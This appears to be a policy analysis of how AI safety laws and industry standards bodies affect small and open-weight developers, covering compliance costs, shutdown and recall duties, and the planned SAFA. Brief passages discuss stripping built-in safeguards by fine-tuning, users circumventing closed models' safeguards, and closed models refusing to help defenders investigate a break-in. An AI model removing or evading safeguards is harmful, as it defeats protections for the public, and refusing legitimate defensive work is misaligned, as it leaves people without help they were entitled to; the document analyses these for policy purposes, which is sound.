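Customers may require a small developer to meet a standard that does not legally apply to it. Airia (2026), which sells software for managing AI compliance, predicts that the duties in Illinois will spread to other firms through contracts and procurement. Airia would profit if that happened, and its prediction is not evidence, but it is plausible. A bank that is used to getting an audit report from OpenAI may ask every other supplier for one, and a start-up without a report would have to pay for an audit or lose the sale. The revenue threshold would then no longer protect the start-up.

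The three states' laws are similar enough that one set of documents should mostly work for all of them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together they amount to a national standard in practice. This similarity spares covered companies from meeting three different sets of rules, but it may also make customers more likely to treat the standard as normal for all developers.

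In the EU, a small firm can take on a large developer's duties. A developer outside Europe might clearly exclude the EU from the places where others may distribute or use its model. If a European start-up builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the Commission considers the start-up the model's provider. The start-up would then have to document a model it did not train, possibly without the information it needs. It can avoid this by choosing a different model, so the effect might be a narrower choice of models, which would not appear in any compliance budget.

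Legal uncertainty is also more expensive for small firms, which have fewer lawyers and are less able to absorb the loss if they guess wrong. The Commission's thresholds for general-purpose models and for fine-tuning are only indicative. A model trained with fewer than 10²³ operations can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile, the Commission says its approach may change, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the AI Act. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* acknowledges that delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities made the Act's burden heavier than expected. Companies had been preparing for rules on high-risk systems without knowing how they would have to show compliance.

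Compliance can also delay a model's release. None of the three state laws makes a developer wait for official approval, but the developer must publish its report by the time of release, and New York also requires large developers to have filed their disclosure statement and paid their fee. Any delay would therefore come mainly from testing or from doubts about what the law allows. ITIF attributes a late European launch of Microsoft's AI assistant to uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act. A company like Microsoft can earn money from other products while it waits, whereas a start-up with one model and a year of cash uses up a twelfth of that cash with each month of delay.

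### Evidence from other regulation

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, provides the best-known evidence that a rule can favour large firms unintentionally. It took effect in May 2018 and applied to firms of every size. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of these vendors fell by 15% for EU visitors. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%, mainly because companies owned by Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest.

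Small vendors lost business under the GDPR because of choices made by the websites that were their customers, regardless of how much the vendors spent on compliance. An exemption for small AI developers would not necessarily prevent the same thing. But websites had a particular reason to be careful, because the GDPR could make them responsible for what their vendors did with visitors' data. The three state laws place no comparable liability on a company that merely uses an AI model, so the effect should be weaker there. It could be stronger in the EU, where a firm that sells a high-risk system has its own duties and needs good documentation of the model inside it.

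The increase in concentration was also mostly temporary. By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration had returned to about their earlier levels, except in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely. This suggests that customers were reacting to the risk of enforcement as much as to the text of the law. If so, small AI developers are most at risk in the months after a new rule takes effect, particularly if they cannot survive a temporary loss of sales.

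Losses among app developers were much larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019, and found that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The paper's economic model implies that, in the long run, app use and the benefit to consumers each fall by about a third.

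These numbers do not carry over to the US state laws. The typical app developer is tiny and had to comply with the GDPR, whereas an AI developer of that size is far too small for those laws to cover. The EU's lower tier is a closer match, since a model can enter it with about $140,000 of computing, although its duties are mostly paperwork and are lighter still for some open-source models. The finding about new apps may be more relevant, because regulators can count companies that close after a rule takes effect more easily than start-ups that are never founded.

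A third study is more useful for rules that exempt small firms, because American regulations often exempt them. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) combines records of the jobs at individual workplaces from 2002 to 2014 with descriptions of each job's tasks to estimate the share of the wage bill that went to compliance work. The average was 1.34%, which matches The Future Society's upper estimate only by coincidence. The share was highest at workplaces with around 500 employees and lower at smaller and larger ones.

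A likely explanation is that the smallest employers are exempt from many rules or escape enforcement, while the largest spread the fixed costs over more staff. If AI follows the same pattern, safety standards will most burden medium-sized companies that have just outgrown their exemptions. In the three states, this would be a developer with slightly more than $500m in revenue, which is not a small firm. In the EU, the new category of small mid-caps extends relief to companies with up to 749 employees, which includes the size at which the burden peaked in America. But a developer with 500 employees that trains a model using more than 10²⁵ operations has the same systemic-risk duties as Google.

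## Which safety requirements can open-weight developers not meet?

A revenue-based exemption does not help a developer that could not comply however much it spent. An open-weight developer has as much control over its model as any other developer until it publishes the weights, so whether it can meet a requirement depends mostly on whether the requirement continues after release.

### Requirements before and after release

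Most of the requirements in dispute are in two texts. The California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks, in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Europe's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out detailed safety and security measures for models with systemic risk.

| Requirement | Where it appears | Can an open-weight developer comply? |
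|---|---|---|
| Test the model before release | SB 1047, EU Code | Yes |
| Document the model | SB 53, EU AI Act | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | SB 53, RAISE Act | Yes, if it learns of them |
| Protect the weights from theft | EU Code | Yes, until it publishes them |
| Build safeguards that survive modification | EU Code | Only before release, and imperfectly |
| Monitor how people use the model | EU Code | Only through public signs of use |
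| Identify users | SB 1047, for operators of computing clusters | No, though a hosting company can |
| Shut the model down | SB 1047 | Only the copies it controls |
| Withdraw or recall the model | EU AI Act | It can stop distributing the model but cannot retrieve copies |
| Force users to update | None of these laws | No |

Any developer can test its model, but testing an open-weight model takes more work. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers to describe how their tests assessed the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A closed lab can test its model with its filters in place, because users always reach the model through them, while an open-weight developer has to test what the model can do without them. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers trained a copy to be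 as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk.

Requirements for safeguards are harder for open-weight developers to meet. Under the EU Code, safeguards should withstand deliberate attack, including fine-tuning, and developers should take account of how they release the model. A closed lab can add filters outside the model and improve them every week, but an open-weight developer can rely only on safeguards built into the weights. Users can often remove these with little effort, as both Hedlin and Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* point out. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data seems to provide longer-lasting protection. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data. The resulting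 models withstood far more retraining than models with safeguards added afterwards, but could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in a prompt.

Whether open-weight developers can meet a monitoring requirement depends on the method it specifies. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, explains that the developer of an open model cannot monitor for harmful uses as a closed provider can, because the model runs on other people's hardware. A duty to log every request would therefore rule out open release. But the EU Code lets developers choose among several methods, such as looking for signs of misuse in software repositories, known malware and public forums, all of which an open-weight developer can do. It might well spot a hacking tool built on its model, though it would be unlikely to notice someone privately asking for help with a weapon.

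SB 1047 assigned the duty to identify users to operators of large computing clusters rather than to model developers. Operators had to collect the identity, contact details and payment method of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A similar duty could apply to companies that host open-weight models. It would reach many users of the largest models, because few people own enough hardware to run them. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Even compressed to four bits per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of eighteen Nvidia H100 chips. The approach fails for small models such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on a consumer machine.

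An open-weight developer could not fully comply with a request under the AI Act to withdraw or recall its model. The European Commission can make such a request to the provider of a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that does not comply. The developer could take down its own download page and ask users to delete their copies, but could not make them do it. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as any measure *aiming* to have it returned, taken out of service or disabled. It has no equivalent definition for models, but if the same meaning applied, a sincere attempt might be enough.

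Requirements to force updates are so far mainly a hypothetical problem for open-weight developers. The nearest European requirement is in the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products generally and calls for automatic security updates where applicable, with an opt-out for users. An AI standard modeled on it would suit an app but would make little sense for a file of weights on someone else's computer.

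### The shutdown clause in SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (State of California, 2024), in February 2024. As introduced, the bill required developers to be able to promptly shut down a covered model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or one of similar ability. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person".

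The dispute was over who that person was. If the bill meant the developer, the clause covered only machines the developer owned or rented. If it meant anyone, the clause covered every downloaded copy, and no developer could publish its weights and comply. A developer could avoid the requirement by showing that it could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability in its model, even after experts modified it. One way to do this was to show that the model scored below another that had already qualified. The broad reading would therefore have threatened mainly open releases at or near the frontier.

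MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that supporters of open models feared that only closed models could meet the requirement. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi replied that the bill had never been meant to make developers responsible for copies held by other people. The June 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* largely settled the matter by replacing "a person" with the developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded any model that people had obtained under a licence that was neither discretionary nor separately negotiated.

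An ordinary open-weight licence fits that description, since anyone can accept it. The standard terms on which a lab sells access to a closed model arguably fit it too, which was almost certainly not the intent. The final text dropped the licence test and required a developer to be able to stop only its own training runs and the models and derivatives it controlled. A separate clause required cluster operators to be able to cut off the computing power a customer was using to train or run models. The state could therefore have had some downloaded copies shut down through the companies hosting them.

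The final bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9 before the governor vetoed it (Bustamante, 2024, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*). By then the shutdown clause was no longer the main obstacle to open release. The bill also prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties. That clause was not limited to copies the developer controlled, so an open-weight developer would have had to consider what strangers might do with modified copies. A closed lab would have had much less to worry about. Still, the clause restricted dangerous releases, and a developer with a harmless model could have satisfied it.

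### The EU exemption for open-source models

The AI Act gives open-source developers fewer duties for less powerful models. They do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or an information package for companies that build on the model. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the matching measures in the Code's transparency chapter do not apply to them. Those outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. Every developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

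To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and information on how to use it, under a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model. CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* adds the condition that the developer does not monetise the model. The Act's preamble counts paid technical support as monetisation, so this condition is harder to meet for a start-up that gives its model away and hopes to earn its income from related services than for a large company with other income.

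The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk. The European Commission states that open-source developers of such models must, like other developers, notify it and take steps to make the models safe and secure. The exemption covers documentation because published weights and architecture already give outsiders much of the same information. But publishing a model is no substitute for testing it for dangerous abilities or reducing them. The Act's preamble adds that safety measures may be harder to put in place after an open release, and therefore stresses early notification.

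The Code (Samwald et al.) requires developers to protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish or securely delete them. Without that limit, a signatory could not publish the weights of a systemic-risk model at all. The Code also exempts any model that is less capable than one already available for download. This exemption helps closed developers too, since protecting a model achieves little when thieves could download a better one.

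Other parts of the Code favour closed release. One safety measure it gives as an example is staged access, which Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, summarises as starting with registered API users and widening access after successful monitoring. Another is not publishing the weights at first. These are examples, so a developer that can keep the risk acceptable in another way may publish immediately. But a developer that follows them needs to run an API service for a while, which takes more effort for a start-up than for a company that already sells one.

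### How the definition of "open" affects release decisions

The exemption rewards openness, but it changes a developer's decision only if the reward is worth more than what the developer gives up by being more open. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) works out when this happens. In the model, one company builds a general-purpose AI model and chooses how open to make it, on a scale from 0 (not released) to 1 (fully open). A second company fine-tunes it for a particular use, and they share the revenue. A regulator sets a threshold θ on the same scale. If the first company chooses a level of openness below θ, it pays a penalty p, which can represent the cost of duties that open developers avoid.

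By opening its model, the maker loses revenue it could have charged for and pays to prepare the release. In return it gains some reputation and saves on hosting. It prefers opening to staying closed when

p ≥ θ × (α₀ + (δ − ε − c) × α₁).

Here α₀ is the AI model's performance before fine-tuning and α₁ is its performance afterwards. The maker's share of the revenue is δ, its reputational gain is ε, and the cost of hosting is c.

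If α₀ and α₁ are both 1, the company would keep all the revenue (δ = 1), ε is 0.15 and c is 0.01, then the penalty must be at least 1.84 times the openness threshold θ. A threshold of 0.25 requires a penalty of 0.46, and a threshold of 0.5 requires 0.92. With a penalty of 0.6, the company meets the lower threshold but responds to the higher one by closing its model completely, so the stricter definition of "open" leads to less openness. Above a threshold of about 0.54, no penalty can get the company to comply, because opening the model that far would lose money, and any penalty large enough to make the closed model unprofitable as well would lead the company to release nothing.

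Qiu and colleagues find that the effect of regulation also depends on how well the AI model performs. If the model is weak, the right threshold and penalty can benefit both companies, because the second company can improve the model a great deal once it has better access. If the model is strong, its maker can earn a lot by keeping it closed, and regulation can at best move some of that gain to the second company.

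In the EU, p is small because the exemption mostly saves paperwork, and it is zero for models with systemic risk because the exemption doesn't cover them. If the formula is roughly right, the exemption should lead few developers to publish their weights and have no effect on the most capable models. It mainly benefits developers that would have published anyway. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out safety risks and competition among several model makers, so their results can't be used to decide how open a dangerous model should be.

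### Is different treatment justified?

Losing control of a model matters only if people can use it to do harm they could not easily do otherwise, which is called the release's marginal risk. Suppose criminals using existing tools cause €20m of damage a month, and would cause €25m with a new open-weight model. The marginal risk is the extra €5m a month. If another developer would have published an equally capable model six months later, the release adds €30m of damage in total, even though nobody can withdraw it. If defenders also use the model to prevent €6m of damage a month, publishing it reduces overall harm.

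Advocates of open weights rely on each step of this reasoning. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that policymakers should ask whether restricting one provider controls an ability at all, or merely decides who can use it easily. Its example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that discovered hundreds of vulnerabilities in Firefox in April 2026. R Street says that restricting access did not contain this ability for long. The lag of only four to seven months in cybersecurity supports the argument, since a rule against publishing one model is unlikely to keep an ability scarce for years.

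But even a few months' delay can be valuable. If a closed model finds a flaw in a widely used program, the program's maintainers can fix it before anyone can download a model that finds the same flaw. Publishing the weights on the first day would give attackers and defenders this ability at the same time. This is a good argument for delay in cybersecurity, where flaws can be patched. It is weaker where no defence will be ready in time, as may be true of some biological weapons. A delay there would only postpone the harm, and the argument for withholding the weights rests on how severe that harm would be.

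Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. Suppose five open-weight models are released in a row, each adding €5m of monthly damage to what the previous one made possible. Each increase looks minor, but together they raise the damage from €20m to €45m a month. A developer that compares its model only with the latest open model will almost always conclude that publication is fine. The Code's security exemption has this weakness. Once any company, signatory or not, publishes a very capable model, signatories with weaker models can stop guarding them under that commitment. A fixed baseline avoids the problem but becomes unrealistic as dangerous abilities spread. As introduced, SB 1047 took a middle course, counting a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model.

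How much open weights add to the risk also depends on the attacker. Anthropic says in its statement on open-weight models that it is irrelevant whether authoritarian governments' models have open weights, because the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese military. This seems right for governments that can build their own models. Publishing weights most increases what attackers can do when they could not train or steal a model and would not get past a closed lab's safeguards.

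Supporters also argue that outside scrutiny makes open models safer. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) says that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure, and that rules penalising them would favour closed ones. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open weights to open-source software, which supports most of the internet. The comparison is only partly right, because some users will not want a safety fix. When a reviewer finds a bug in open-source software, the maintainers can publish a fix that most users will want. If a researcher finds a way to make a model refuse dangerous requests more reliably, that can improve the next release, but a person who wants the dangerous answers will keep the old version.

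Access to weights still has defensive value. Hugging Face's staff used an open model to investigate the July 2026 break-in after closed models refused to help. A ban on open models would have taken that tool from them, and they had no time to apply for an exception. Closed models are not completely under control either, since thieves can steal their weights and users can sometimes get around their safeguards.

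Different treatment is therefore justified for the fairly small group of models that can cause severe harm in ways that no downloadable model already can and that safeguards in the weights cannot reliably block. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes that the degree of openness depend on a rigorous risk assessment. For other models, requiring developers to control every copy would exclude competitors without making anyone much safer. This applies to most models more than a year behind the frontier, because comparable ones can already be downloaded. The hard cases are the few open-weight models that come close to the best closed ones, as Kimi K3 did when Moonshot released it. The Wire China reports that within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a widely watched ranking for building websites and app interfaces.

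### Has a safety standard stopped an open release?

There is no documented case of a safety standard preventing a developer from publishing weights. SB 1047 never took effect. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, August 2026) stated that the United States had no legal tools for regulating published weights. The closest case is in Europe, where Meta withheld its image-processing Llama models from EU users in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. But Meta's main complaint was about data protection and the use of Europeans' posts for training, which have little to do with catastrophic risk.

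Companies have sometimes held back open models for their own safety reasons. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests and released it a few weeks later. In April 2026, Digitimes relayed a report that Meta might limit the open versions of its new models for safety reasons, for instance by giving them fewer parameters. Safety and commercial motives are hard to separate in a case like Meta's, because keeping the strongest model closed may be safer but also gives the company something to sell.

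Commercial reasons explain the best-documented cases of labs withholding model weights. In spring 2026 Alibaba released two new Qwen models only as hosted services, and another Chinese lab, Z.ai, did the same with GLM-5-Turbo. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes the shift to the labs' need for money, because they had far less investment than their American competitors and the Chinese government praised open source but did not fund it. According to Digital Today, Alibaba Cloud justified its decision on one of the two Qwen models by citing download figures that showed the series was less popular with developers.

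*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes how Alibaba later published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, after keeping every model in its top "Max" line closed since January 2025. Moonshot and Z.ai had been competing for the lead in open weights while Alibaba stayed out. A company that closes its best models to earn money and opens one when its rivals gain attention is responding to the market. If a safety rule had caused the closures, Alibaba would have needed the rule to change before it could publish.

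The Chinese government is now the most likely source of an actual ban on releasing open weights. According to CNAS (2026), Reuters reported in July 2026 that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and that the options included a ban on public release. Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system in which developers could publish basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. Draft export controls followed in October, which CNAS saw as a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights. The draft falls well short of a ban, since it would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports.

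*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that new open models have kept appearing even though observers have predicted a Chinese crackdown since DeepSeek's success in January 2025. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft controls. Fear of future rules may still have kept some start-ups from attempting open releases, which this record would not show. But so far the open-weight developers that closed their best models have mostly done so to earn more from them.

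## Who is writing the standards, and who is left out?

Competitors can also disadvantage a developer by controlling the standard it has to meet, and in the United States three of the leading labs may soon have that control. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September 2026 that the three companies planned to create their own standards body, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

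### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies have confirmed only the outline of the plan. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body's name, SAFA, and its timetable and duties come from unnamed people familiar with the plan. There appears to have been no announcement of a launch by early December.

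In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also published plans. According to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, all three wanted a single body to set standards and certify compliance, but they disagreed about how much power the federal government should have.

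The labs first wanted a body under federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order to create one, but the order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. So a company that the early plans leave out helped bring about the lack of federal oversight.

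SAFA is still very different from its model, FINRA. 财联社's *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026) notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. Under the Securities Exchange Act, FINRA must generally admit any qualified broker, and firms it rejects can appeal to the SEC. The SEC also reviews FINRA's rules, which may not burden competition more than the law's purposes require. FINRA reserves three board seats for small firms. SAFA's founders could voluntarily copy all of these safeguards, but no outside body could force them to keep them.

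李 lists four proposed tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how labs should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- accrediting independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members doubted it had the resources to keep up.

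The group also hadn't settled who could join. It expected to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluating, so its founders could decide when their competitors must follow rules that those competitors had no part in writing.

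Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it is also unclear how SAFA would enforce anything. A voluntary body can expel a member or refuse a certificate, but that matters only if others care about membership or certification. If large customers bought only certified models, or a state accepted only SAFA's auditors, a developer would have little choice but to comply.

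The choice of leaders could make SAFA more independent than its list of founders suggests. The people under discussion included Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Beth Barnes, who founded METR and would be a scientific adviser. Another possible adviser, Paul Christiano, advises CAISI but also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached all of the people it was considering.

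### The Frontier Model Forum and the White House accord

The same labs already belong to an industry group with selective membership. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to support safety research and develop good practice. According to Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*, members at launch had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety and be willing to contribute to joint projects.

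The Forum's founders defined "frontier" models as those that would exceed the abilities of existing ones, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Taken literally, that definition would exclude any developer even slightly behind the leaders, which includes every open-weight developer today. The Forum has not been that strict. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, when Meta was the best-known American publisher of open weights. But a company with one good model and no safety team would struggle to meet the other two membership criteria, and the existing members judge whether a company meets them.

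The Forum's criteria matter less than SAFA's would because the Forum does not certify anyone. A developer outside it misses some meetings and shared research but can still sell its models.

A third group of companies is working directly with the White House. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The accord also says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). If that happens, six very large companies will have written the first draft of a law that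 applies to other developers.

The accord has moved faster than SAFA. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported on 6 December that the six companies are due to hire their auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. They may therefore choose auditors before anyone has settled what qualifies a firm to audit an AI developer. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai reasonably asks who audits the AI auditors, though Desai's company sells such audits and would benefit from a formal system of accreditation.

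### The unpublished US testing framework

The US government also has rules for testing models before release, but most developers cannot read them. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Participating companies could see the framework, but smaller labs could not. In November, The Information reported that officials would not disclose the framework's contents (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

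Officials have good reasons to keep some of this secret. A test for help with biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information, and a model trained on published test questions can score well without being safe. Those reasons justify withholding the questions, but they don't justify keeping a small lab from finding out which models the government wants to see, how long the tests take or what happens after a bad result. A lab planning its first frontier model needs that information about a year before release, when it is raising money and designing safeguards.

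### The European committee and the Open Secure AI Alliance

Europe's process is much more open on paper. A joint committee of two official European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is drafting the AI Act's technical standards, which mainly concern high-risk systems. Once the European Commission formally recognises a standard, a company that follows it will be legally presumed to meet the matching parts of the Act. Independent experts led the drafting of the Code of Practice, which covers general-purpose models.

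Any company can try to join the committee through its national standards body, but taking part requires staff time. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias baked in* (January 2025) that 55% of the 143 members represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four members each.

These figures are a better measure of who attends than of who decides. National delegations vote on the final standards, so four employees of one company do not have four votes. The corporate share also combines large firms with small ones, and a consultant may work for either. But participants work out most of a standard in drafting meetings, long before a vote. If following the work properly takes one expert two days a week, a twenty-person start-up would give up 2% of its working time to send one person, while Microsoft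 can assign four with no noticeable effect on its other work.

The committee's procedures have since become less favourable to outsiders. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC let a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts, and allowed a standard to skip the usual final vote if it passed an earlier one. The changes save months, which helps every company waiting to learn what the Act requires, but they also give small developers less time to notice problems and fewer chances to object.

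Supporters of open models also have an organisation, the Open Secure AI Alliance. Nvidia launched it as a rival to the closed labs' efforts and then moved it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The move should reduce Nvidia's control, though many of the foundation's projects give a seat on the governing board to whoever buys the most expensive membership. Companies that run open-weight models need chips, so Nvidia benefits commercially from rules that let more companies publish and run models, just as a closed lab may benefit from rules that let fewer do so.

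A second body gives open-weight developers a place to write standards, but buyers may not accept them. If a bank or government accepts only SAFA's certificate, a developer with only the alliance's certificate will not win the contract. If buyers accept both, the two bodies will compete. That would limit SAFA's power to exclude developers, but it might also tempt each body to attract them with easier tests.

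### How control of a standards body can exclude competitors

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs in September 2026 of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said the dispute was about who writes the guardrails and who gets to participate, not whether AI needs them. SAFA has no rules yet, so nobody can say that it has treated a competitor unfairly. But its proposed tasks would give its members at least four ways to treat competitors unfairly, even without rules that are expensive to follow.

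Members of a standards body know what a test will involve while they are still debating it, so they can start preparing before other developers. If they agree on a test in January and publish it in April, and preparation takes four months, members are ready in May and everyone else in August. If Moonshot had needed to wait another 90 days for a certificate before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model would have been 154 days behind the best closed models at release instead of 64, and some customers who would have chosen it over a closed model in November would no longer have wanted it in February.

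The choice of benchmark can give two developers with identical models different results if the test includes the software around the model. Suppose a model answers 10% of dangerous requests, and a closed lab adds a filter that blocks 95% of those answers. The closed product then fails 0.5% of the time, while the bare weights fail 10% of the time. With a pass mark of 1%, only the closed product passes. People who download the weights can run them without the filter, so the gap isn't simply bias. Whether the test is fair depends on how much risk releasing the weights adds, which a pass mark doesn't measure. A standards body whose members all sell closed models may never think to measure that added risk.

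Members can also gain from a test without intending to, because their engineers naturally write tests for the dangers they have seen in their own products, using tools they already have. An outsider then has to build those tools from scratch.

A small change in the definition of "frontier" can determine which competitors a standard covers. In early December 2026, a standard for every model within six months of the best would have covered both Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind. A three-month limit would have excluded both, Kimi by two days.

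A developer outside the definition avoids the cost of testing but may be unable to get a certificate that its customers want. For a firm like the €50m challenger in the earlier example, the certificate could be worth more than it cost. Members who wanted to harm competitors could therefore write the definition to include those that could not afford the tests and exclude those that would gain from passing them. It would be hard to prove they did this on purpose, since any definition needs a cut-off.

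If developers need an approved auditor, whoever approves auditors controls how many developers can get an audit. Suppose SAFA accredits four firms and each can complete five audits a year. If the three founders each release six models a year, they use 18 of the 20 places, and all other developers compete for the remaining two. The founders wouldn't need reserved places, because they could book early and pay more. SAFA could easily defend accrediting too few auditors as a commitment to quality, and in the first year that defense might be true.

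Accreditation controlled by the labs is at least as likely to produce weak audits that any developer could pass. Labs that accredit their own auditors may prefer lenient ones, and a firm that depends on three clients for most of its income has a reason to keep them happy. Weak audits would be bad for safety but would not exclude anyone. A competitor of the labs could therefore object to SAFA's control of accreditation for fear of being excluded, while a safety advocate could object for fear that audits would be too lenient.

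### The practical case for starting with few members

The strongest argument for a small group is that the larger one failed. The plan for a public body needed support from across the industry and from the administration, and it got too little from both. Three companies have three bilateral relationships to manage, while twenty have 190. Stigler's explanation of why small groups organise easily applies here too, although he was explaining how industries obtain rules that serve themselves.

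Some of the work also has to stay within a small group for a while, because developers of the most capable models learn about new dangers first, and a detailed account of how a model broke into a computer network would help attackers if it leaked. The founders can also pay for large-scale testing, which Hassabis expected to need substantial funding to attract skilled staff and buy computing power. A body that relied on equal contributions from start-ups could afford very little of either.

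Leaving smaller developers out at first may even help them. The labs best able to absorb the expense would pay for early tests that turn out to be badly designed. If SAFA covered only its founders' models and published what it learned, an open-weight developer would benefit for free.

These arguments support having a small group test the founders' own models. They are much less convincing for accrediting auditors and defining which models are frontier models, because those decisions affect companies outside the group and neither task involves much dangerous information. Early choices also tend to last. Once three labs have built their testing systems around one set of benchmarks and auditors have trained their staff to use it, a company that joins in the second year will find it hard to change anything, even with good reasons.

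李 reports that some people in the industry share this worry, particularly about open-weight developers' access to standard-setting. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical for a different reason, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation in response to public concern. If SAFA turns out to be one of these, few people will take notice of it, so it will exclude few competitors.

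### The request for a US antitrust exemption

Competitors who write standards together also risk breaking competition law, which in Europe has its own tests for who must be able to participate. In the United States, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. They wanted to coordinate a slowdown in AI development rather than run a standards body. The administration objected that the exemption would be "moat-digging" that protected the companies from competition. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time.

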